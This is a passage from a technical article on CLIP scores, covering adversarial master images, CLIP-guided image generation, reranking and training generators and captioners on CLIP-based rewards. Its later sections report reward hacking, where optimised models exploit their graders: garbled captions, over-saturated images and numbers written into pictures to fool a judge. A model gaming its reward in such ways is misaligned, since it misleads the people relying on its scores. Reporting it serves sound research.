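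They report a learned scale of about 117.8 and a bias of −12.9 in one trained model, which puts the threshold at a similarity of 0.11. When they scored ImageNet photographs with a model of the same size and resolution, 95 per cent of the true pairs scored above 0.041 and 95 per cent of the wrong pairs scored below 0.017. One threshold can therefore separate most of these pairs, but it would be near 0.03, so even SigLIP's learned threshold doesn't suit every kind of text.

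The altered pictures that Freiberger and colleagues made for SigLIP nevertheless clearly outscored real photographs, so relative training can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. It may still contribute, because the experiment doesn't show how vulnerable SigLIP would have been if it had been trained on the same data with CLIP's loss.

The threshold probably helps so little because it sets a minimum for a match and doesn't require true matches to score much higher. With the learned values above, a pair with a similarity of 0.2 already has a match probability of 99.998 per cent, so moving the two embeddings closer barely lowers the training loss. In the eight SigLIP models that Bangachev and colleagues tested, the average similarity of true pairs was between 0.095 and 0.138. A meaningless image can outscore these pairs with a similarity far below 1.

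SigLIP's loss would heavily penalise a high-scoring meaningless image if it appeared in training as a mismatch for the caption. A wrong pair with a similarity of 0.3 would add about 22 to the batch total before averaging, while a typical wrong pair adds almost nothing. But ordinary training data doesn't contain images optimised against the model. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues replaced some training images with random noise to test how well SigLIP copes with bad data, but they labelled the noise as a match for the original caption, which wouldn't teach the model to reject noise.

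### The gap, missing examples and fragile encoders

SigLIP's failure does not rule out three other explanations, because SigLIP and CLIP have all three in common. These are the modality gap, the lack of optimised images in training, and the general sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in pixels. Bangachev and colleagues found the modality gap in each of the eight SigLIP models, where a flat surface could separate all the image embeddings from all the text embeddings.

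Experiments directly support the gap as an explanation. When Freiberger and colleagues halved the gap, the best new master image outscored 63 per cent of the photographs in its targeted classes instead of nearly all. They also found that the embeddings of an original picture and an altered version that looks like it had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. In Liang and colleagues' sample, random pairs of photographs averaged 0.47. The comparison is rough because the CLIP models differ, but the altered picture's embedding seems to lie outside the area occupied by photographs.

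However, meaningless images can also fool networks that have no modality gap. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, whom Freiberger and colleagues cite, evolved unrecognisable images that ordinary image classifiers assigned to a class with high confidence. Those classifiers had a fixed set of labels and no text encoder. Each image fooled them about one class, so the gap may still help to explain why one image can score higher than photographs for many captions.

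Missing training examples must matter to some extent. Zhai and colleagues found that SigLIP did almost as well when they kept only the mismatched pairs with the highest loss, and that keeping only the easiest ones didn't work at all. Much of what the model learns about mismatches therefore comes from difficult ones, and a master image would be an exceptionally difficult mismatch for thousands of captions.

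Training on such images has had mixed results. When Freiberger and colleagues included noise and a master image in every training batch, a new search still found another master image. This was a fairly weak version of the remedy, because they updated the master image with only one round of evolutionary search per training step, while a full search took tens of thousands. CLIP-JEM, which trains on newly optimised images, had more success, but it also used adversarial training, so its results don't show how much the added images contributed.

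The best evidence for fragile encoders comes from FARE, one of the robust versions of CLIP described earlier. FARE keeps CLIP's text encoder and leaves ordinary photographs close to their original positions, so the concept regions are the same and the gap should be nearly the same. Yet searches for images that match a single text produced recognisable features with FARE but noise with ordinary CLIP.

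This suggests that the image encoder's fragility is the main reason high-scoring images look meaningless. Fragility alone doesn't explain how one image can outscore the right photographs for ten captions, which also requires the captions to be fairly close together and the photographs to be far from them. FARE should still have both properties, so searching for one image that matches all ten painting titles on FARE might produce a recognisable mixture of the paintings that outscores every one of them.

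## What happens when CLIP steers an image generator?

Steering a generator with CLIP usually makes its images fit the prompt better, but the rise in CLIP score overstates the improvement. In a 2021 OpenAI experiment, CLIP guidance raised the score more than another method did, yet people thought the other method's images matched their captions better and looked more realistic.

Steering changes only the image being made, not the generator's weights. Because the generator mostly produces natural-looking pictures, a search has fewer ways to reach a high CLIP score than if it adjusted pixels directly, but it still finds some.

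### Searching a generator's inputs

Many generators turn a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. A program can adjust this code $z$ instead of the pixels, looking for the picture $G(z)$ with the highest CLIP score:

$$\max_z\; s(G(z),T)$$

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe a popular program of this kind, which had been public since April 2021. Its generator, VQGAN, builds a picture from a grid of codes. The program works as follows:

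1. Start from random pixels, or from a photograph that the user wants to edit, and convert them into a latent code.
2. Turn the code into a picture and make many altered copies of it, with random crops, flips, changes of perspective and colour, and added noise.
3. Measure how far each copy's embedding is from the prompt's embedding, and average the results.
4. Follow the gradient back through CLIP and the generator to improve the code, and repeat from step 2. Crowson and colleagues used 400 rounds.

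They also added a penalty on large values in the code, because the pictures otherwise often contained patches of unwanted texture. VQGAN can evidently produce many images that don't look natural, so using a generator isn't enough to restrict the search to natural-looking ones.

In a test with twelve prompts, people rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, while minDALL-E, an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, averaged 2.7. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, but they gave minDALL-E an advantage by picking its best image out of five.

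### Averaging over altered copies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) show in *FuseDream* why the altered copies matter. They steered BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, towards "A photo of a cat", starting from a code that produced a dog. The CLIP score went up, but the picture was still a dog with slightly different colours, because the search had found an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs.

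Their remedy, AugCLIP, is the average CLIP score over random alterations $A$ of the image:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(I,T)=\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[s(A(I),T)\bigr]$$

The alterations change the colours, shift or resize the picture, or cut out a patch. When the program maximised AugCLIP instead, the dog soon turned into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by about as much as in the first attempt, so it could not be used to distinguish the two outcomes. AugCLIP also resisted a small pixel attack that easily raised a photograph's plain CLIP score.

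A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose that the slope for one pixel value in copy $k$ is $m+r_k$, where $m$ is the same for all copies and $r_k$ varies randomly around zero. The average slope over $n$ copies is

$$m+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

If the $r_k$ are independent, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so 64 copies reduce it to an eighth. A cat's ears still raise the score after the picture has moved a few pixels or changed colour, so most of their effect is in $m$. A fine pattern that works only at one exact position contributes mainly to the $r_k$, which largely cancel out. The alterations do little harm to the picture's meaning, since CLIP's training images varied in colour and viewpoint.

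There is also a theorem about averaging over random noise, in Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. If a score always lies between $-C$ and $C$, its average over noise of strength σ has a slope of at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

This limit is too loose to guarantee much for CLIP. For noise of a tenth of the brightness range, the slope is at most about 8. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 2/255 moves it a distance of about 3, so the theorem limits the change in score only to about 24, even though the score can only range from −1 to 1. The evidence for averaging therefore has to come from experiments.

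In one such experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often a model could pick an image's true caption from 100 captions. They tested this with CLIP and with an older model that also matches images with text.

| Images | CLIP as judge | Older model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| FuseDream, best result by CLIP | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| BigSleep, an earlier program that steers BigGAN with CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
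| DM-GAN, a generator trained with the older model | 65.5% | 91.9% |

Each of the three systems scores higher than real photographs on the model it was optimised for and lower on the other model. FuseDream's score on the other model is close to that of the photographs, so most of its improvement seems to be real. BigSleep's images score well on CLIP but rarely on the older model. AugCLIP probably accounts for part of the difference between FuseDream and BigSleep, but FuseDream also starts its search from the best of 10,000 random codes.

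### Several CLIP models at once

Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, tested such safeguards without an image generator. Their program adjusts the density and colour of points in a three-dimensional grid so that CLIP gives high scores to pictures of the resulting object from many camera angles. It uses no example objects, so its only information about what a bonsai plant or a pizza looks like comes from CLIP.

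When the images weren't altered, the results were noisy and didn't resemble the prompt. Changing colours, shifting the picture and cutting out patches produced suitable textures, but they were scattered in space. Placing random backgrounds behind the object made it hold together. Using both kinds of alteration gave the clearest objects. Random changes of perspective helped with some prompts but made the results for others look too smooth, almost like cartoons.

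Alterations can also make the search harder to start. When Lee and Chang used them without a penalty that encouraged a compact, centred object, the grid stayed empty. They suspect the alterations left the program without a useful gradient at the beginning.

The choice of CLIP model also mattered. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 produced coherent objects, but the larger ViT-L/14 produced noise, even with the alterations. Lee and Chang suggest that adversarial images may be easier to find for larger models.

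Adding the scores of ViT-L/14 and one of the smaller models often gave finer detail than using either model alone. A real petal should raise both scores, while a pattern that exploits only one model raises only that model's score. The combination did worse on some prompts, including the pizza, perhaps because raising each score required different changes to the object.

Lee and Chang also compared their two versions with Dream Fields, an earlier method. They guided all three with ViT-B/16, then measured how often a CLIP model matched an object to the correct prompt out of 153.

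| Method | Judged by the guiding model | Judged by ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid adjusted directly | 90.8% | 83.0% |
| Grid produced by a small neural network | 98.7% | 88.2% |

Dream Fields scored higher than the directly adjusted grid on the CLIP model used for guidance, but far lower on a second CLIP model. Lee and Chang found many of the Dream Fields objects unrecognisable, which is consistent with the second model's scores. Scoring with a second CLIP model can therefore expose results that exploit the first.

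### Guiding each diffusion step

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At step $t$ it looks at the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $T$, and predicts the average $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of the slightly cleaner image that should come next. CLIP guidance moves that average in the direction that raises the similarity between image and text:

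$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid T)=\mu(x_t\mid T)+w\,\Sigma(x_t\mid T)\,\nabla_{x_t}\bigl(f(x_t)\cdot g(T)\bigr)$$

The number $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The program then samples the next image near the shifted average, so the generator and CLIP both influence every step.

Half-finished images are a problem for ordinary CLIP, which learned from finished ones. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a new CLIP model on images with added noise and told it how much noise each image contained. Other programs keep the public CLIP model and show it the diffusion model's current guess at the finished image. If $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the noise that the model believes is present, this guess is

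$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $\sigma_t$ and $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ are the known strengths of the noise and the image at that step. The guess is often blurry early on, so these programs usually need altered copies and extra penalties to get recognisable images. Nichol and colleagues found that their noise-trained CLIP gave equal or better images without such additions, though they judged this by looking at examples.

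Experiments with image classifiers also favour training on noisy images. Shen and colleagues followed the gradients of two classifiers, one noise-trained and one ordinary, for 1,000 steps without a diffusion model. Only the noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the target class. When they used an ordinary classifier to steer a diffusion model towards an indigo bird, one attempt failed despite reaching a low classifier loss.

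Classifier-free guidance does without a second model. During training, the diffusion model sometimes receives an empty text instead of the caption, so it learns to predict the noise both with and without a description. When generating, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t\mid T)=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t\mid T)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\bigr]$$

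At $w=1$ this is the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt. At $w=3$ it is three times as far from the prediction for the empty text.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) developed their method partly because guiding a generator with a classifier resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier. They worried that classifier guidance might improve common quality metrics only because those metrics also depend on classifiers. Their formula contains no classifier gradient, so sampling doesn't search for weaknesses in a separate classifier. The images can still become less varied as the guidance weight $w$ increases.

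### GLIDE's two kinds of guidance

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on GLIDE, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. As they varied the strength of each method, classifier-free guidance did better or nearly as well on most of the trade-offs between quality and variety. The exception was the CLIP score, which CLIP guidance could raise much further.

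They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial images for the CLIP model used for grading. To check, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one matched the caption better or looked more realistic, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

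| | Fit to caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

These scores imply that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance 62 per cent of the time on fit to the caption and 71 per cent of the time on realism. The CLIP score had ranked the two methods in the wrong order on fit to the caption, which it is supposed to measure.

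But CLIP guidance beat no guidance 69 per cent of the time on fit to the caption, and it made almost no difference to realism. The unguided model had also received the caption, so this gain was in addition to what the generator achieved from the caption alone.

Nichol and colleagues had first used human ratings to choose the guidance strength for each method, 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance, so the table shows CLIP guidance at the strength people rated best. Stronger guidance would presumably have raised the CLIP score further without making people like the images more.

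One CLIP model guided the image generator, and another scored the images. The guiding model was a ViT-L that worked on small, noisy images, and the scoring model was OpenAI's smaller, public ViT-B/16. However, the scores weren't an independent check, because both models were trained on the same kind of task and half of the guiding model's main training data came from the dataset used for the public CLIP.

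This seems to conflict with the *CLIPAG* experiment, whose drawings other CLIP models could hardly recognise. One likely reason is that GLIDE's generator and the noise-trained guide suppress the fine patterns that raise only one model's score. The images may still benefit from biases that CLIP models share, such as giving a high score to the right objects in the wrong arrangement. If so, a low score from a second CLIP model is a strong warning, as with Dream Fields, but a high score is only weak evidence that the image matches its prompt.

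The human ratings don't prove that the CLIP-guided images were adversarial in the strict sense. People may rate an image as a worse match for its caption because it looks odd, while CLIP's score may depend less on realism. Either explanation makes the CLIP score a poor way to compare the two methods.

Crowson and colleagues got the opposite result with a smaller version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released. On their twelve prompts, people gave CLIP guidance an average of 3.3 out of 5 and classifier-free guidance 2.3. CLIP guidance won on ten prompts and tied on the other two.

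The small GLIDE had 300 million parameters in its main model, and OpenAI had removed pictures of people, among other things, from its training data. When Nichol and colleagues steered it with a public CLIP trained on unfiltered data, it began to produce face-like objects. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what a generator has learned, while CLIP can add information from its own training. CLIP guidance is therefore likely to be most useful when the generator has learned little about the subject of the prompt.

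### Choosing among finished images

A gentler way to use CLIP is to rerank a batch of finished images and keep only the highest-scoring ones. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced DALL-E, reranked 512 images per caption. Two standard measures of image quality improved with more images, but the gains became small after about 32.

Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E, which they ran both with and without reranking. GLIDE used classifier-free guidance and no reranking. The percentages are how often people preferred GLIDE. Temperature controls how much randomness DALL-E uses.

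| DALL-E's images | Fit to caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no reranking | 83% | 91% |
| Temperature 1.0, reranked by CLIP | 71% | 89% |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 80% | 84% |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked by CLIP | 69% | 87% |

CLIP reranking, which kept the best of 256 images in the published examples, clearly improved how well DALL-E's images fit their captions but had no consistent effect on realism. The gain in caption fit was about 100 to 120 Elo points. CLIP guidance improved GLIDE's caption fit by about 135 points, also with little effect on realism. The comparison is rough because the generators differ, but it suggests that CLIP guidance at a carefully chosen strength can be about as useful as reranking.

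The main advantage of reranking is that it limits how badly things can go wrong. If a certain kind of adversarial image makes up a share $p$ of a generator's output, the probability that at least one appears among $N$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^N\le Np$$

CLIP can only select from images that the generator has made. If the generator produces an image once in a million samples, the probability that it appears among 256 samples is below 0.03 per cent. Guidance doesn't have this limit, because the gradient can lead the generator to images that it would almost never produce by itself.

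### Reranking and guidance in 2025 and 2026

Selecting images with CLIP still improves the output of recent generators, but other selectors do better. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to choose from 96 images per prompt made by FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.82. The overall grade from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model used to judge the images, rose from 84.3 to 86.2 out of 100, while a separate rating of visual appeal fell slightly.

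Selecting for visual appeal alone, without using the prompt, raised the Gemini grade almost as much, to 86.0. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, reached 87.1, and a combination of all three selectors reached 88.2. Ma and colleagues call it "verifier hacking" when a search exploits a selector's biases. They found only mild verifier hacking with FLUX, which they attribute to the selected images remaining typical of what the generator produces.

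*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) compares methods for selecting among images generated by Infinity-2B, a model that builds images from coarse to fine. Each method chose one of 195 images, and a standard set of tests then scored specific properties of the chosen image from 0 to 1.

| Selector | Colours | Spatial relations | Counting | Time per image |
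|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.54 | – |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 14 ms |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 25 ms |
| LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 500 ms |

CLIP didn't help with spatial relations here, as expected from its known weakness, although Ma and colleagues saw an improvement from 0.24 to 0.30 with FLUX. CLIP's remaining advantage is speed, but ImageReward is nearly as fast and did better on every property in the table.

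Selecting images for a high CLIPScore also improved their ImageReward scores, but searching harder added little. Choosing from 54 images raised the average CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.78 and the ImageReward score from 0.94 to 1.08. Riise and colleagues then tried larger batches and searches that kept only the most promising versions at each stage of generation. These raised CLIPScore to as much as 0.86, while ImageReward stayed between 1.07 and 1.16.

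Vision-language models have since become a common choice for this job. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues made them faster in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) by giving the selector the generator's internal representation of an image before it is turned into pixels. This cut the combined time for generating and checking images by 63 per cent.

Classifier-free guidance has become standard, but *Guidance Matters* (2026) warns that ImageReward and similar models favour images made with strong guidance. A new guidance method can therefore appear better simply because it effectively increases the guidance strength. Replacing CLIP with a grader trained on human preferences doesn't remove the problem that GLIDE revealed.

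*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes simple versions of steering directly with a reward model's gradient as adversarial and says that they produce artefacts, especially when generating images from text.

Some newer methods use CLIP only to set the strength of classifier-free guidance, which leaves much less room for adversarial patterns. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) trains a small network to choose the strength at each step, with the CLIP score as part of its reward, and leaves the generator unchanged. Its images had the same average CLIP score (0.306) as images made with a constant strength of 7.5, but a better FID (28.4 instead of 31.2). *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) adjusts the strength while an image is forming. It uses a CLIP model retrained on noisy, half-finished images,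 and adds separate evaluators for written text and numbers, two of CLIP's weak points.

Direct CLIP guidance is still used for more specialised tasks. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to edit pictures with text in a system based on a single image. Such a system contains little information about language to amplify, so CLIP has to supply it. The system still averages over random crops, flips and colour changes, much as VQGAN-CLIP did in 2021.

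## What happens when generators and captioners are trained on CLIP rewards?

Training a model on CLIP rewards usually improves the match between images and text at first, then makes the output worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. A captioner trained on the plain CLIP score mentioned more details, but its captions became ungrammatical. An image generator trained on the score produced images that matched their prompts slightly better, but other scores suggest that the images became less appealing.

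Training a generator on HPSv2 rewards causes a more dramatic failure, in which images collapse into garish colours. But HPSv2 is a version of CLIP retrained on human preferences, so this collapse isn't evidence about the plain CLIP score.

### Captions with broken grammar

Captioning models usually learn to imitate human captions, and many then train further to raise CIDEr, a metric that counts word sequences shared with those captions. Human captions in standard datasets mostly name the obvious objects, so models trained either way tend to leave out details. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) therefore uses CLIPScore, which needs no human captions, as the reward.

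Their captioner first learned by imitation and then trained on the reward. For each image $I$, it writes a quick caption $c_0$ by always taking the most likely next word, and a second caption $c$ by keeping five candidates in play. Training then changes the weights θ in the direction

$$\bigl(R(I,c)-R(I,c_0)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(c\mid I)$$

If the second caption has the higher reward $R$, it becomes more probable. If it has the lower one, it becomes less probable.

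| Training after imitation | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right photograph found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The last column shows how often a search using a caption returned the photograph it was written for as the top result. Captions from a model trained on CLIPScore did better than human captions, which succeeded 29.5 per cent of the time. But a CLIP model ran the search, so this isn't an independent test.

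Comparing the captions with new human descriptions gives better evidence that they gained real detail. Five people described the background, objects and relations in each of 1,000 images. The captioner trained on CLIPScore recovered 20.8 per cent of the background words in these descriptions, compared with 13.1 per cent for the one trained on CIDEr.

But its captions were hard to read. One caption for a photograph of parked planes ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP's training never required well-formed sentences, and word order has little effect on its score, so adding such fragments lowered the captioner's reward little or not at all.

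### A grammar score

Cho and colleagues repaired this by teaching CLIP's text encoder to recognise bad grammar:

1. Take human captions and damage copies of them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words.
2. Add a small network that reads the text embedding and estimates the probability $g(c)$ that a caption is an undamaged one.
3. Train this network and the text encoder together, while keeping CLIP's usual loss and leaving the image encoder unchanged.
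4. Train the captioner on a reward that combines both scores:

$$R(I,c)=2\cdot\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c)$$

The grammar score has a large influence in this formula. Going from clearly broken to clearly correct grammar can add as much as 1, while training on CLIPScore alone had raised CLIPScore by about 0.1, which adds 0.2.

The new caption for the planes was "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". It mentions the wet ground, which the CIDEr-trained captioner had left out, but wrongly puts the planes on a terminal. The repaired captioner kept about two thirds of the improvement in finding the right photograph. The alternative, adding CIDEr to the reward, kept the captions close to human ones but lost most of that improvement.

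Human judges comparing captions for 50 images preferred the repaired captioner 51 per cent of the time and the CIDEr-trained one 31 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. The result was closer against the captioner trained only by imitation, at 49 to 42 per cent. On relations between objects, a known weakness of CLIP, the result was 44.6 to 44.2.

The judges didn't see captions from the unrepaired model and weren't asked about grammar, so the evidence for the repair itself comes only from the automatic scores and the examples.

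### How a score trains an image generator

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation). It treats each step of removing noise as a decision. The current noisy image and the prompt are the situation, and the slightly cleaner image is the action. Training repeats these steps:

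1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each, and keep every intermediate image.
2. Score the finished images. The intermediate ones get no reward.
3. Compare each score with the average for the same prompt and divide the difference by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage $A$, which is positive for better-than-average images.
4. Change the weights so that the steps behind images with a positive advantage become more likely and those behind images with a negative one become less likely.
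5. Limit the size of the change, then generate new images with the updated model.

For a noisy image $x_t$ and a prompt $T$, the direction of the change in step 4 is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,T)\Bigr]$$

DDPO needs only the reward's value, so it works with any reward, including image file size. If the reward is differentiable, training can instead backpropagate its gradient through the generator to update the weights. The gradient indicates which pixel changes raise the reward, so this method may find exploits sooner.

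Training can also improve results on prompts where reranking can't help. For some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the original generator never produced a successful image, so reranking had no good image to select. After training on many animals and activities together, the generator improved on these prompts too.

### Rewards with and without CLIP

Researchers have trained image generators on many rewards, and only some of them use CLIP:

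| Reward | What it does | Relation to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Compares the image with the prompt | CLIP itself |
| HPSv2, PickScore | Predict which image people would prefer | CLIP retrained on human choices |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Rates attractiveness without the prompt | Small model on top of CLIP embeddings |
| ImageReward | Predicts human preferences | Built on BLIP instead |
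| UnifiedReward | Grades the image with a large multimodal model | Doesn't use the CLIP score |
| Grounding DINO | Detects the objects named in the prompt | Doesn't use the CLIP score |
| LLaVA with BERTScore | Describes the image in words and compares them with the prompt | Doesn't use the CLIP score |

HPSv2 and PickScore share CLIP's design but learned a different task, so a flaw in either may be absent from the plain CLIP score.

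DDPO's best-known exploit involved the last reward in the table. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and BERTScore measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

This is a typographic attack on LLaVA. CLIP is also vulnerable to such attacks, so a generator trained on the CLIP score might learn to use them, but this experiment didn't test that.

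The other rewards also led to unwanted changes. Training on the aesthetics predictor turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. Rewarding images for being hard to compress eventually produced pure noise. Black and colleagues say on their project page that training on each of their objectives eventually destroyed any meaningful content.

### Training on the plain CLIP score

There is less evidence about generators trained on the plain CLIP score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, backpropagating the reward through the last two denoising steps. They also tracked three other scores: HPSv2 (which they call HPS) and two from their own reward models, ICT (how well the image represents the text) and HP (human preference).

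| Score | Start | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.29 | +3.4% | +6.6% | +7.3% |
| ICT | 0.77 | +0.3% | +4.5% | +6.2% |
| HPS | 0.26 | −0.1% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| HP | 0.78 | −0.1% | −1.0% | −4.4% |

The rise in ICT suggests that the images matched their prompts better. But in the last 100 steps, the CLIP score rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. Ba and colleagues report that when training on the CLIP score breaks down, the images are pixelated, blurry and short of detail.

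Stopping at the best checkpoint avoided most of this damage. At that checkpoint, the average CLIP score on a standard set of prompts had risen from 0.337 to 0.355, and the other scores were about the same or slightly higher. However, training on HP alone raised the average CLIP score to 0.354, so using CLIP as the reward barely improved even the CLIP score.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) tested a plain CLIP model, PickScore and HPSv2.1 as rewards. All three made images more realistic and detailed, but CLIP helped least. The paper reports no reward hacking with any of them.

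An image can get a high CLIPScore even if it lacks the main thing requested. In an image-editing example from *FASTER* (2026), optimisation raised CLIPScore from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding the requested sunglasses. A different method added visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271.

### HPSv2 and the collapse at step 160

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. The reward kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, which doesn't use the CLIP score, the images became unnaturally dark instead.

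They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of images for each prompt and compares them with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward for image $i$, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Dividing by σ makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Two made-up groups of four images show this:

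| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The differences in the second group are a hundred times larger, but both groups have the same effect on training. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. In their experiment, the eight images in each group started from the same noise, so they looked similar, and HPSv2 often gave them nearly identical scores. If HPSv2 gives slightly higher scores to images with strong colours, that small bias can determine which image ranks best, and training then pushes the generator firmly towards stronger colours.

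HPSv2 must also have a consistent bias towards saturated images, because normalisation alone wouldn't produce a steady drift. If the tiny differences were random, they would mostly cancel out over many groups.

Other automatic scores may not reveal this problem. In the main comparison, images from the HPSv2-trained generator tended to be over-saturated but scored slightly higher than the original model's images on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor. However, performance on a benchmark of detailed prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8 per cent.

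### Distorted objects under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPSv2, Grounding DINO, a multimodal model fine-tuned to check whether an image fits its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. They didn't train on the plain CLIP score.

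Each reward mainly improved the scores most closely related to it:

- HPSv2 produced vivid, over-saturated images and made the generator worse at including the right objects in the right arrangement. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.
- Grounding DINO and the multimodal model led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower scores for appearance.
- Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvements, but the images still looked over-saturated.

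Distorted objects appeared with all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The researchers tested whether reward models detect such faults using 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible artefacts. HPSv2 scored the image without them higher in 53 per cent of pairs, hardly more than chance. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68 per cent when ties count as half.

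HPSv2 training had mixed effects on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. The small Janus-Pro model's overall score rose from 0.28 to 0.36, while the larger model's fell from 0.47 to 0.45.

### Staying close to the original model

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form used for language models. For an image generator, it becomes

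$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,T)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(x\mid T)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid T)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for image $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when the new model often produces images that the original would rarely produce. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

The penalty limits how far training can go, but it doesn't distinguish a useful change from an exploit. *MIRA* (2025) shows a similar trade-off for images optimised for darkness without retraining the generator. Strengthening the penalty or stopping early kept the images closer to their prompts, as measured by CLIPScore, but made them less dark.

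Black and colleagues cite research on language models suggesting that such penalties may work no better than early stopping. They used no penalty and picked the last version of each model before its images visibly deteriorated. This method is simple but requires a person to inspect the images.

An automatic metric can reveal an exploit only if it measures something that the exploit damages. *GDRO* (2026) examined a generator trained on GenEval, a reward for including the right objects. Some of the generator's images got the maximum score although they had lost most of their detail. A separate score for how well images fit their prompts rose as the problem got worse, so the paper used only scores for coherence and style to detect it.

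Some of the damage may also be reversible without retraining. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adjusts the sampling process of an over-optimised model to approximate a model that is not over-optimised. In tests on three over-optimised models, this made their images statistically closer to those of the model being approximated, with the largest effect on the worst cases.

### Changing how training uses the reward

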